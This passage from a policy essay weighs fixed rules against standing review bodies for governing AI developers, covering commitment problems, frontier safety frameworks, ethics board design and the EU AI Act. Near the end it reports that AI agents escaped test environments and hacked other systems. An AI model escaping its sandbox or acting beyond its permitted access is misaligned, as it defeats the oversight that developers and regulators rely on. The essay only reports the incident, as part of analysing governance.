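A government that can bind itself beforehand also counts the effect on building, and stops at

A + B·C = 0

The answers agree only if expectations do not change what people do (B = 0) or their actions do not affect welfare (C = 0). On the flood plain, B is positive and C is negative, so a government that can bind itself provides less protection and achieves higher welfare.

Kydland and Prescott find the same pattern in patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone copy it immediately, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where citizens' interests do not conflict.

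### A developer at its own danger level

An AI developer that promises to stop at a danger level can be in the same position as that government. It makes the promise while that level is still some way off. Because of the promise, cautious researchers join the company, customers trust it more, and legislators may decide they can leave the matter to the industry.

Then a new model reaches the danger level before the safeguards are ready, with rivals close behind. The company already has the researchers and the customers, and stopping would let those rivals overtake it. Its executives may sincerely believe the world is safer with a careful company in front, so carrying on seems right for everyone. But rivals could have predicted this reasoning when the company made its promise, and if they did, they had no reason to slow down.

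The parallel is imperfect, because the government in the flood plain example learned nothing new between making its promise and breaking it. A developer may learn that rivals have moved faster than expected, or that the danger is smaller than it looked, and may reasonably change its plans in response. However, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the developer is responding to news or changing its mind in a way that was predictable all along.

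*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back is impossible or costly. The commitment is credible if others believe it will be kept. A developer that promises to stop development but can still back out will keep its promise, if it considers only money, as long as breaking it would cost more than stopping. Suppose a breach would cost the company $5 billion in lost trust. It would accept a six-month stop that cost $2 billion because its rivals were far behind, but not one that cost $10 billion because they were close. A promise backed only by reputation is therefore weakest in a close race, when it matters most.

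How long a leader can stop without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a halted leader. If that is right, the leader could stop for three months and still be ahead when it restarted. A promise to stop until the safeguards are ready is harder to keep, because nobody knows how long that will take.

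Faster safety research may not solve the problem, even if it makes the stops shorter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern of behaviour, the leader runs a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either the research or the rival catches up. But a race is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

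The model also gives some reason to set the danger level low. In the pausing pattern, firms that are tied both pause if they are not too far ahead of safety research, but they race beyond a certain distance. If the danger level is low, companies reach it while they still have reason to stop.

### If-then commitments and flat bans

Developers usually write such promises as if-then commitments, with a capability threshold as the "if". In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a developer finds that its model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will strengthen security, control who can use the model and monitor its use in real time.

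People can agree on this form of rule without agreeing about the future. A developer that thinks the danger is decades away loses little by promising to act when it comes, and one that expects it next year gets a plan for it. This form is also more flexible than an absolute rule such as "No flood relief, period." *Rules vs. Discretion*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's introduction to Kydland and Prescott's work, explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers fix the responses in advance.

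*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) defends making commitments conditional on what rivals do. It starts from the view that competition probably leads developers to invest too little in safety. It suggests that future AI agents able to develop AI or run AI companies could commit not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, so long as others do the same. Human managers could make the same bargain. Such a promise openly addresses the excuse that rivals are pressing ahead, since everyone knows beforehand that it lapses if they do. However, a single determined rival can release everyone else from the promise, and the parties need some way to check what the others are doing.

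*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make binding commitments can also help people extort others or engage in brinkmanship, and can leave them unable to back out when the stakes are high. If a company made its danger level impossible to change, it could not correct a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing.

For a few uses of AI, the best rule may still be an unconditional one. Schauer imagines somebody who thinks torture is always wrong unless the victim is a torturer. That person might still support a ban on all torture, because people would abuse the exception. The same reasoning supports a flat refusal to help anyone build a biological weapon. A few people who ask might be doing honest defensive research, but an AI company cannot reliably tell who they are, and one wrong exception could kill a great many people. The argument is much weaker for most computer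 security requests, where honest users are common and a single mistake usually does less harm.

### What outsiders can see

Kydland and Prescott recommend rules that are simple and easy to understand, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them. Publishing a company's rules makes breaches easier to notice in the same way. If a framework rules out a release above a stated test score, an employee who knows the score can refuse to take part or report the breach. A journalist who obtains the score can compare it with the published limit without judging whether the release was wise. A customer whose contract includes a usage policy can ask a court to hold the company to it. If the company had promised only to "act responsibly", each of them would first have to establish what that required.

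The benefit depends on wording that commits the company to something. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they clearly promised to halt development if their safeguards fell short. None scored above 50 per cent, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". A journalist could catch OpenAI breaking its promise but would struggle to catch xAI, because its wording lets it decide whether to shut anything down.

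Outsiders also need the facts. One option in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is for a company to stop capability research and give the freed computing power to safety research. Somebody would then have to confirm that the capability research had stopped and that the freed computers were doing safety research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out having crossed a threshold. The public learned this because the companies chose to announce it.

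A clearly worded rule also shows people how to get around it. A driver doing 65 in thick fog has not broken a 65-mile-an-hour limit. Similarly, an AI developer can run every required test without looking for dangers the tests miss, or release a model that scores just below the threshold. An early-warning level set well below the threshold helps with the second problem, because a model that scores just under the threshold has already triggered a closer look. It helps less with the first. For that, the developer would need to let testers look for problems nobody had listed, which again relies on judgment.

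Standards do not remove the problem either. Korobkin notes that a standard may depend on the conduct of other firms in the same business. A company meets such a standard as long as it is no worse than its competitors, and in a race they may all get worse together. A rule can have the same flaw. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that Meta promised to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, which measures the model's risk against what is already possible. Each dangerous model released by a rival would therefore reduce what Meta's promise covers.

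### Staleness and the power to amend

Rules become outdated more easily than standards do, but their defenders can reply that they never asked for rules to be permanent. Salvador argues that obsolescence is a normal part of how law develops, and that the real failure is an institution's inability to notice and respond in time. A company that reviews its rules often should avoid much of the damage. But frequent revision brings back the flood plain problem. If the government could quickly repeal its promise, the families would build as though it had never made one. Schauer reaches a similar conclusion from legal theory. He argues that a rule is not a rule for an institution that may set it aside whenever doing so would serve the rule's purpose. He adds that rules have little or no role where the same party both makes and applies them.

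Fixed rules matter much more in a frontier safety framework, which binds the company that wrote it, than in an acceptable-use policy, which binds customers, who cannot amend it. If executives can raise a danger threshold the same week a model reaches it, the framework is little more than a statement of what they currently intend. It still has some value if they have to publish the change, because they will then have to explain it to their staff and the press.

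Kydland and Prescott suggest making rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass rules for economic policy that took effect only after two years. A two-year delay is far too long for AI, but a company could give three months' notice of a change. It could also tighten its rules at once and give notice only before loosening them, since stricter rules don't let it escape its promise.

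Even so, the right notice period may be hard to find. If the missing safeguards will take six months to build, a company with a three-month notice period can announce a looser rule, wait three months and carry on without them. To prevent that, the notice period must be at least as long as the work on the safeguards, but this also keeps outdated rules in force for that time. An emergency exception would help with outdated rules, but executives who see a rival catching up will be tempted to call that an emergency. The company can also repeal the notice period unless somebody else can hold it to the delay through a contract, a law or a veto over amendments.

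## The case for a standing body that judges cases

A company can follow every rule it has published and still face a case those rules do not settle. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a family car, but fluent English speakers can disagree about whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture", meaning that a word has a core of settled meaning and a fringe where people can dispute whether it applies.

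Hart thought careful drafting could not remove the fringe. Drafters do not know every combination of facts that will arise, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The drafters of the park rule wanted quiet, but they never considered how much quiet they would give up to let children play with toy cars. Somebody has to make that choice when the first toy car arrives, because studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not settle it.

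Suppose a usage policy bans "unauthorised access to computer systems". The ban clearly covers a thief with a stolen password. But a customer might give an AI agent their bank password and ask it to pay bills, even though the bank's terms forbid sharing passwords. The customer has authorised the access but the bank has not. When models could only write text, the policy's drafters had no reason to specify whose authorisation counts.

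Rules remain useful despite their open texture, because most cases fall in the core. These include some of the gravest, such as a request for help making nerve gas. The argument for a standing body is strongest where new abilities keep producing cases on the fringe and a wrong answer would do serious harm.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, looked for ways to avoid both rigid rules and a lack of rules. One was to let officials and citizens soften a rule where it is too rigid, and to treat this as a legitimate way of revising it. A standing body gives a company a way to do this openly. Without one, an employee who sees a rule producing an absurd result may ignore the rule and tell nobody. Sunstein also favoured rules that settle who is entitled to decide something and leave the outcome to them. An AI company does this when it lets a hospital choose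 how frankly its assistant discusses drug doses, which leaves fewer cases for anyone to judge.

### What a late decision can learn

Someone who decides later also has more facts, including some that earlier research could not have revealed. A regulator considering a new safeguard often does not know what it would cost each firm, and firms have reason to exaggerate. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) shows that a regulator can sometimes learn these costs by announcing a vague requirement and watching what firms do.

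They write about banks, but their main numerical example works equally well for AI firms. In dollars, a safeguard might be worth $500,000 to the public for each firm that has it. It costs some firms $100,000 and others $1 million. Nobody knows what share of firms have low costs, and every share from none to all is equally likely. Installing the safeguard late, or removing it, costs an extra $50,000. The regulator must set the same requirement for every firm.

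If the regulator writes a rule at the start, its best guess is that half the firms have low costs. The average cost is then $550,000, which is more than the safeguard is worth, so the regulator requires nothing and the public gains nothing. Under a standard, events go differently:

1. The regulator announces that firms must take "due care" and that it will look at whether they have the safeguard.
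2. Each firm uses its own costs as a clue to everybody else's. A low-cost firm puts the chance of a strict requirement at about 70 per cent, while a high-cost firm puts it at about 20 per cent.
3. Low-cost firms install the safeguard immediately, to avoid paying extra later. High-cost firms wait.
4. The regulator counts the installations and so learns how many firms have low costs. If the share is above 55 per cent, it requires the safeguard of everyone. Otherwise it requires nothing, and the low-cost firms remove theirs.

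If 80 per cent of firms turn out to have low costs, the strict requirement brings a net gain of $210,000 per firm. If only 30 per cent do, removing the unneeded safeguards costs an average of $15,000 per firm. Averaged over all possible shares, the standard gains about $76,000 per firm, while the rule gains nothing.

The gain is larger when the regulator knew less beforehand. When Kotowski and colleagues assume that middling shares are more likely than extreme ones, the gain falls to about $46,000. This favours late decisions in a field as uncertain as AI, but firms must also be able to change course cheaply. If late installation or removal costs more than the safeguard itself costs a low-cost firm, the firms no longer sort themselves, and the best rule does at least as well as the standard. A company can add a filter to a model's outputs fairly late, but it may have to repeat months of work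 if a regulator objects to how it trained the model.

The firms in this example are also too small to affect the outcome. A single large firm knows the regulator is watching only it. Even a low-cost firm would hold back if installing the safeguard would reveal its low costs and bring a strict requirement, while holding back would bring a lax one. And if late installation is expensive enough, the firm can leave the safeguard out and count on the regulator to give way, just as the families on the flood plain counted on their dams. A rule set in advance prevents this. Even with one large firm, a standard can still work better than a rule when the cost of changing course is moderate. The firm then installs the safeguard because it expects to be ordered to if it doesn't, and the regulator sets a lax requirement that only a high-cost firm finds worth using.

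An AI company's review committee that watches thousands of business customers is much like the regulator with many small firms, while a body overseeing a handful of frontier developers is closer to the regulator with a single firm. A developer could build a product around a model that lacks some safeguard, then tell the body that adding the safeguard now would be ruinous. The body would struggle to tell whether the developer had planned this or had been unlucky.

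Kotowski and colleagues also assume that the regulator knows what the safeguard is worth to the public, though they concede that this may be hard to know in practice. For a new AI danger, that value may be the biggest unknown, and the regulator can learn only the firms' costs from their behaviour.

### Five choices in designing a board

Their regulator can enforce its decisions, but a company's own committee may not be able to. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out what a company has to decide when it creates such a board. It defines an ethics board broadly, as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour.

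| Choice | Main options | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, review risk management, interpret principles, hear whistleblowers | A dangerous plan goes ahead because questioning it is nobody's job |
| Legal structure | A separate organisation under contract, or a group of employees | Managers close the board or punish its members |
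| Membership | Who appoints and removes members, their expertise, their hours | Members lack the skill, time or independence to object |
| Decision-making | Voting rules, power to call meetings, binding or advisory decisions | The board deadlocks, meets too late or is ignored |
| Resources | Funding, information, outside experts | The company starves the board of money or misleads it |

Schuett and colleagues treat a model's release as a decisive moment because a company should find and fix dangerous flaws before the public can use the model. They also see promise in having the board hear from whistleblowers. For example, an engineer might find a severe flaw, but their boss might want to release the model anyway and threaten to fire them. The engineer could report the flaw to a board that is independent of management, without leaking secrets. However, if the board also helps assess risks,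 other teams may check less thoroughly because they assume it will catch what they miss.

Choosing a legal structure means trading independence against knowledge. A committee of employees can learn what is happening from colleagues, but senior managers can disband it at any time. A separate organisation is harder to disband and can use a contract to hold the company to its decisions, but it depends on the company for much of its information. Meta separated itself from its Oversight Board by funding a trust, which funds a company that contracts with the board's members. Schuett and colleagues expect few AI companies to accept a board this independent, because it would reduce the companies' power.

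They suggest that a special committee will often be the best way to choose the board's first members, and that the board should then choose their successors. Poor appointments can end a board quickly, as happened when Google closed its outside AI council a week after announcing it. The company should be able to remove a member only for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for how the member decided a case. Members also need enough time for the work, because someone who gives the board an hour or two a week cannot examine a complicated model release in much detail.

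Rules on voting and meetings can determine whether the board acts at all. If eight of ten members must be present for a vote, three absences prevent the vote. A board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency the company would prefer to keep secret.

Even a binding decision may not stop the company. If it breaks its contract with the board, the worst legal consequence is liability for the breach, so a company facing a close rival might decide to pay damages. The board can also publish its objections, and its members can threaten to resign. Both may work better than a lawsuit if the company's staff would leave in protest.

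A board also needs information it can trust. Managers can withhold a test result, delay it, or hide it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to check important claims against several sources, and they expect internal auditors and outside assessors to be the most objective. They also warn that a company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage. Meta reduced this risk by funding its trust several years in advance.

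These recommendations rest mostly on reasoning and a few examples, so they cannot show how much a well-designed board reduces risk. Schuett and colleagues describe an ethics board only as an extra "layer of defense" that mostly supports or duplicates work done elsewhere, but they think the duplication is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

### Precedent and the cost of delay

Customers need to know what a board will decide before they build a product, and they can learn this from precedent. Suppose a usage policy bans "deceptive impersonation", and a film studio asks to recreate a dead actor's voice. The board agrees because the actor's family has consented and the credits will mention the AI. The next studio then knows that consent and disclosure matter. If a later request involves an actor with no living relatives, the board has to decide only what replaces the family's consent. After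 enough decisions, the board will have supplemented the vague clause with fairly definite rules, each drawn from a real case.

Before those decisions exist, people may have very little guidance. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* describes how Montana replaced its numerical speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. The change led to many lawsuits, and the state's supreme court struck down the law because it did not give drivers enough notice of what it required.

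Kaplow's example shows how expensive it can be to wait for a court to settle a point. If 1,000 disputes arise before it does, at $50,000 each, the total is $50 million. A rule that settled the point at the outset would have been worth writing even if the research for it had cost many millions.

That bill depends on how fast disputes arrive and how long the decision takes. If the 1,000 disputes arrive evenly over two years, about 42 arrive each month, at a monthly cost of $2.1 million. A board that picked one of the earliest cases and published its decision after two months would cut the total to about $4.2 million, provided that everyone else followed the decision. Courts usually have to wait for somebody to sue and then appeal, while a standing body can look for a suitable case. Meta's Oversight Board has a committee that sets criteria for choosing cases.

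The precedent also has to last. If a new model will make it obsolete six months after the first dispute, a board that decides after two months gives customers four months of guidance. If the board takes five months, customers get only one month of guidance and have already paid for most of the disputes before it rules. Kaplow's example is therefore a strong objection to a slow body in a fast-moving field, but a much weaker objection to a quick one.

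A board can provide more guidance by ruling broadly, but it risks basing a broad rule on an unusual first case. If a well-known security firm asks for code that exploits a software flaw, the board might decide that "security firms" may have it, and the next request could come from criminals with a convincing website. A narrow ruling about that one firm avoids the mistake but gives other customers almost no guidance. In *Problems with Minimalism*, a later article on the US Supreme Court, Sunstein (2006) argued that narrow rulings can leave other people with a severe burden of decision and may produce more errors overall, but he rejected a general preference for either narrow or broad rulings. A board could reduce the problem by deciding several similar requests together, though this would cause some delay.

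Precedent is also the usual reply to Scalia's charge that judges who decide case by case can be inconsistent without anyone being able to prove it. If a board publishes its reasons, it has to name the difference it sees between two cases, and outsiders can check whether it treats the same difference the same way next time. Publication may not be enough, so the board could also require a larger majority to depart from an earlier decision than to follow it. Reviewers applying a fixed rule can also be inconsistent when it is unclear whether the rule covers a case.

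Computers may make it easier to predict how standards will be applied. Law & Liberty describes a hypothetical car app that uses past court decisions, the weather and the state of the road to tell a driver what speed a court would find reasonable. An AI company could offer customers a similar tool trained on its board's decisions. The tool would probably work well for the fiftieth voice-cloning request, but it would be much less reliable for the first request involving an ability no earlier model had, the kind of case that most needs a board.

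### The companies' argument for judgment in models

Anthropic has made a related argument about how its Claude models should behave. In January 2026 it published a new 84-page "constitution" for them, whose primary audience is Claude itself (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was moving from a simple list of principles, such as picking the least racist or sexist response, towards teaching the model the reasons for acting in certain ways. A spokesperson said that models facing new situations need to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Anthropic kept some hard constraints, including a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

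OpenAI has moved some way in the same direction. In October 2026 it published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced changes to the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI wants them to use good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly apply, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new text on two dangers. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases people did not fully anticipate, which is Hart's problem again, but one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. If a user asks the model to send an angry email, for example, it may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their regret as their decision. Mowshowitz thinks the Model Spec still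 consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also argues that better models will still need explicit guidance, because people disagree about what is "helpful and safe" and a more intelligent model cannot settle a disagreement about values. It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success can be tested objectively. If "helpful and safe" were the only rule, the model would make every decision about what to refuse, and the public would have no definite policy to debate. OpenAI expects ambiguity to cause more problems as models become more capable. It compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs explicit rulings to supplement it.

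The judge in all these documents is the model, so only part of the argument applies to a standing body. The point about unforeseen cases does apply, because a new committee member who knows why a rule exists will probably handle a strange case better than one who has only memorised its wording. Committees may even need fewer detailed rules than models, because they can ask for documents and interview the customer. OpenAI gives its models specific policies partly because they rarely have full information about a user's situation.

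Other differences weaken the comparison. A model can judge millions of requests a day, while a committee might manage a few dozen a month. Companies can also test a model on thousands of invented cases before relying on it, which would be impractical with a committee. Most importantly, companies want their models to stay under human oversight, including the company's own, whereas people usually want a standing body because it can oppose the company. A company can trust its model's judgment without accepting that anyone else should be able to overrule its executives.

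### Capture and unchecked power

Critics of standing bodies expect them to drift towards the company's point of view, which political scientists call capture. Members may want to be reappointed, or may come to like the people they deal with. The model of late decisions does not rule this out. As Kotowski and colleagues note, a regulator with narrower interests would weigh those instead of the public's, so it would use what it learned about costs to serve its interests more precisely.

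Defenders can reply that a company willing to appoint a compliant committee would probably write loose rules too. Secure terms, advance funding and published decisions make it harder for the company to control the committee, and outsiders can at least see when a member resigns in protest. But the company has to agree to each of these protections, which weakens the reply, because the companies that most need them are the least likely to agree.

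A board that resists capture might also block a release that would have done a great deal of good, and nobody elected its members. Schuett and colleagues mention one possible check, which is to let the company's directors overrule the board if they can match its majority. If 80 per cent of the board voted to block a release, 80 per cent of the directors would have to vote to allow it. This protects the company from an eccentric board, but it also lets united directors overrule the board every time. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that a central organisation could oversee the boards of several AI companies, but they leave how it would work to later research.

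Defenders of standing bodies add that companies would still have to use discretion without a board. Whatever rules a company has written, somebody will decide whether an AI agent may use a customer's bank password. Without a board, that person will often be a product manager with a launch date to meet, who gives no reasons and leaves no record. A board that publishes its decisions is more accountable than that manager, even if nobody elected it. But this argument applies only to cases that the rules leave open, and does not justify letting the board set aside a rule whose meaning is clear.

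## The case for combining the two

If a company needs rules for the cases it can foresee and a body to judge the cases those rules leave open, it also has to decide how to divide the work between them. The right division will change as people learn more about the technology. Lawyers and AI executives have proposed several ways to manage that change. Most of these proposals are aimed at government regulation, but a company could use nearly all of them.

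### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers the fullest plan. It recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", along with specific rules for the few requirements that are already clear enough. Regulators and outside assessors would closely watch how developers comply, while governments quickly build up the staff and skills they need to regulate AI. As people learn which safety measures work, more of the principles should become specific rules.

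The starting point is what lawyers call principle-based regulation, in which the law states broad aims and companies work out how to meet them, under supervision. British financial firms, for example, must show that treating customers fairly is central to their business, but they decide what that involves. American biosafety guidance is far more specific and even covers where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks.

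Regulation can also move from rules towards principles. American nuclear regulators first imposed detailed requirements on power plants, but from the 1990s they relied more on principles because the requirements were a heavy burden and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. AI differs in an important way, according to Schuett and colleagues. Nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry because the military developed the technology first, whereas AI regulators began with less.

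To set an upper limit on how detailed a requirement should be, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how far companies' interests match the public's. They then ask whether legislators, regulators, or the organisations that write voluntary technical standards should supply the detail. The job should go to whoever has the expertise and information, can update the requirement easily, and shares the public's interests. It also matters whether a higher authority can supervise whoever does the job.

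They apply these questions to nine safety practices. One is "responsible capability scaling", which requires a developer to have what most companies now call a frontier safety framework. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People understand many of the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast, so a detailed rule could easily aim at the wrong danger.
2. Nobody has settled where capability thresholds should lie or how to test for them, and experts disagree about which safeguards would be enough. A detailed rule could therefore require the wrong conduct.
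3. Most of the expertise and the private test results are inside the companies, and the requirement may need updating faster than legislators, regulators or standard-setters usually manage. None of them is well placed to write the details.
4. The law should therefore require each developer to have a framework and describe its purpose and main parts. The developer writes the thresholds, and the regulator oversees them.

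The question about interests supports the opposite conclusion, because a developer with close rivals has reason to write a loose framework. Schuett and colleagues accept either a more specific rule or considerable oversight as a remedy, and here they rely on oversight.

They argue that requirements for what developers report to governments, by contrast, should be quite specific, because regulators already know roughly what information they need and companies want to protect trade secrets. A single law could therefore be vague about when a developer must halt but precise about what it must disclose.

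### Seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their plan and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Events since 2024 support some of them much better than others.

The case for combining fixed rules with standing judgment bodies rests on the assumption that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly. The shorter doubling time that METR reported in November 2026 supports this. So does *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer (Amodei, 2026).

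They also assume that many safety practices are still new. This is true of measuring dangerous abilities, since METR's own tests stopped giving reliable results above 16 hours, and of slowing development down. Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. Reporting has matured faster. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so this part of the plan may be ready to become fixed rules.

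The evidence is mixed on whether developers are best placed to invent safety practices. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its own models for much of the searching. No outsider could have done that without extraordinary access. But Schuett and colleagues themselves credit METR, a nonprofit, with first developing the kind of scaling policy that the companies later adopted.

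Few people now dispute that developers' interests differ from the public's. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Governments can do more to change regulators' limited expertise and information than to change the other assumptions. The state laws should already give regulators more information. Expertise is harder to acquire. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the country needs AI expertise that AI companies do not own.

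The plan's most important assumption, which hardly anyone has tested, is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible because an inspector can ask an engineer to explain a test without knowing how to design one, but the inspector can judge only what the company reveals.

Finally, Schuett and colleagues assume that developers can cope with not knowing exactly what the law requires. The largest developers probably can. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced new delays and asked for government power to block training, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. A start-up with one lawyer would find the uncertainty much harder to manage.

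If all seven assumptions hold, the early years are dangerous because developers have reason to interpret the principles loosely and regulators lack the skills to catch them. A government that passes the principles but never builds the capacity to enforce them is left with a vague law, which could be worse than a crude rule.

### Presumptions, expiry dates, reviews and triggers

Governments and companies can also join rules and judgment more tightly, within a single requirement.

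A presumptive rule applies unless somebody gives a good reason for an exception. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer then has extra duties but can present evidence that the model is an exception, and the European Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Most cases need only a calculation, and the developer, which knows most about the model, has to justify any exception. Presumptions can also protect companies. As Schuett and colleagues explain, a company that follows an official European technical standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the law that the standard supports.

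A rule with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 when it failed to renew them. An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a rule, but they can renew it as a matter of routine, or political deadlock can end a rule that most of them wanted to keep.

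Expiry dates suit an acceptable-use policy better than a safety framework. If a ban on certain security research lapses every six months, the company has to justify it to customers again, but executives who want to escape a danger threshold can simply wait for it to lapse. A company could avoid this by having a stricter threshold take effect when the old one expires, so that delay would hurt the people who want to launch.

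Mandatory review keeps a rule in force but requires someone to examine it regularly. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, argues that this requirement is weak because the Commission is free to conclude that nothing needs changing. He compared eight European digital laws and found that six used phrases such as "where appropriate" to make revision optional.

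Schrepel would instead tie revision to measured outcomes. *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, in The Regulatory Review, suggests revising the law when the number of reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs exceed a set threshold. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could also start the process once the data crossed a threshold. A company could similarly reopen any clause of its usage policy if, say, more than a tenth of customers' appeals against that clause succeeded in a month.

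A lower threshold detects more real increases in incidents but also causes more false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system normally causes 10 serious incidents a quarter, and that they happen independently. A trigger set at 15 incidents would go off by chance in about one quarter in twelve. If the true rate doubled to 20, it would go off in that quarter about nine times in ten. A trigger set at 20 would almost never go off by chance, but it would fail to go off nearly half the time when the rate doubled. Incidents also rise when more people use a system, so a rate per user would work better than a count. Even then, a company that reports honestly would set off the trigger sooner than one that hides its failures.

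A trigger determines when to revise a rule, but not what the new rule should be. Someone still has to judge whether 20 incidents mean the rule is too loose, too complicated to follow, or aimed at the wrong problem.

### What the EU could change, and what needed a new law

The AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024, and its parts differ greatly in how easily the EU can change them.

| Part of the Act | Who can change or decide it |
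|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system, list of banned uses, starting dates, maximum fines | The European Parliament and the Council of member states, by passing a new law |
| List of high-risk uses, computing threshold for systemic risk | The Commission, by a "delegated act" that Parliament or the Council can block |
| Detailed safety measures in the code of practice for general-purpose models | The code's drafters, with the Commission's approval |
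| Whether one particular model poses systemic risk | The Commission, case by case |

The original design regulated AI according to its use, such as screening job applicants. Then ChatGPT arrived, which people could use for almost anything, and legislators had to add late provisions on general-purpose models, with duties based on what a model can do. Schrepel takes this as proof that broad definitions cannot make a law "future-proof". The drafters could make the change because the bill was still open, but after enactment it would have needed a new law.

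The Commission's power to amend the list of high-risk uses makes some later corrections easier. It can add uses and, contrary to what Schrepel writes, Article 7(3) of the Act also lets it remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if the change would not reduce overall protection. Schrepel objects more convincingly that delegated acts are slow in practice and that only the Commission can start a revision.

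The code of practice comes closest to the plan of Schuett and colleagues. The Act sets the aim by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code, published in July 2025, describes how they can do so, including by writing a safety framework. A developer that refuses to sign must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. Meta refused, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. New editions of the code can add detail without a vote in Parliament.

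Two changes in 2026 did need legislation. The Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028. The earliest of those duties would have begun on 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment came into force. Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

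Eight months is quick for European legislation, but at METR's latest doubling time, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows almost fivefold in that period. Unlike the ban, the postponement also disadvantaged companies that had prepared for August 2026, because they had spent money early. Companies that had gambled on a delay were right, and they may gamble again as December 2027 approaches.

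The EU's duties for general-purpose models also took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. The duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). During the year in between, the EU had principles without the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues consider essential.

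The outcome of an early test of the new powers may depend on the Act's fixed text. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption might cover such testing. If they are right, neither a new code nor bolder enforcement by the Commission can bring that testing under the Act.

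### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined an American law that would mix rules with judgment. It has five parts, and Parekh notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

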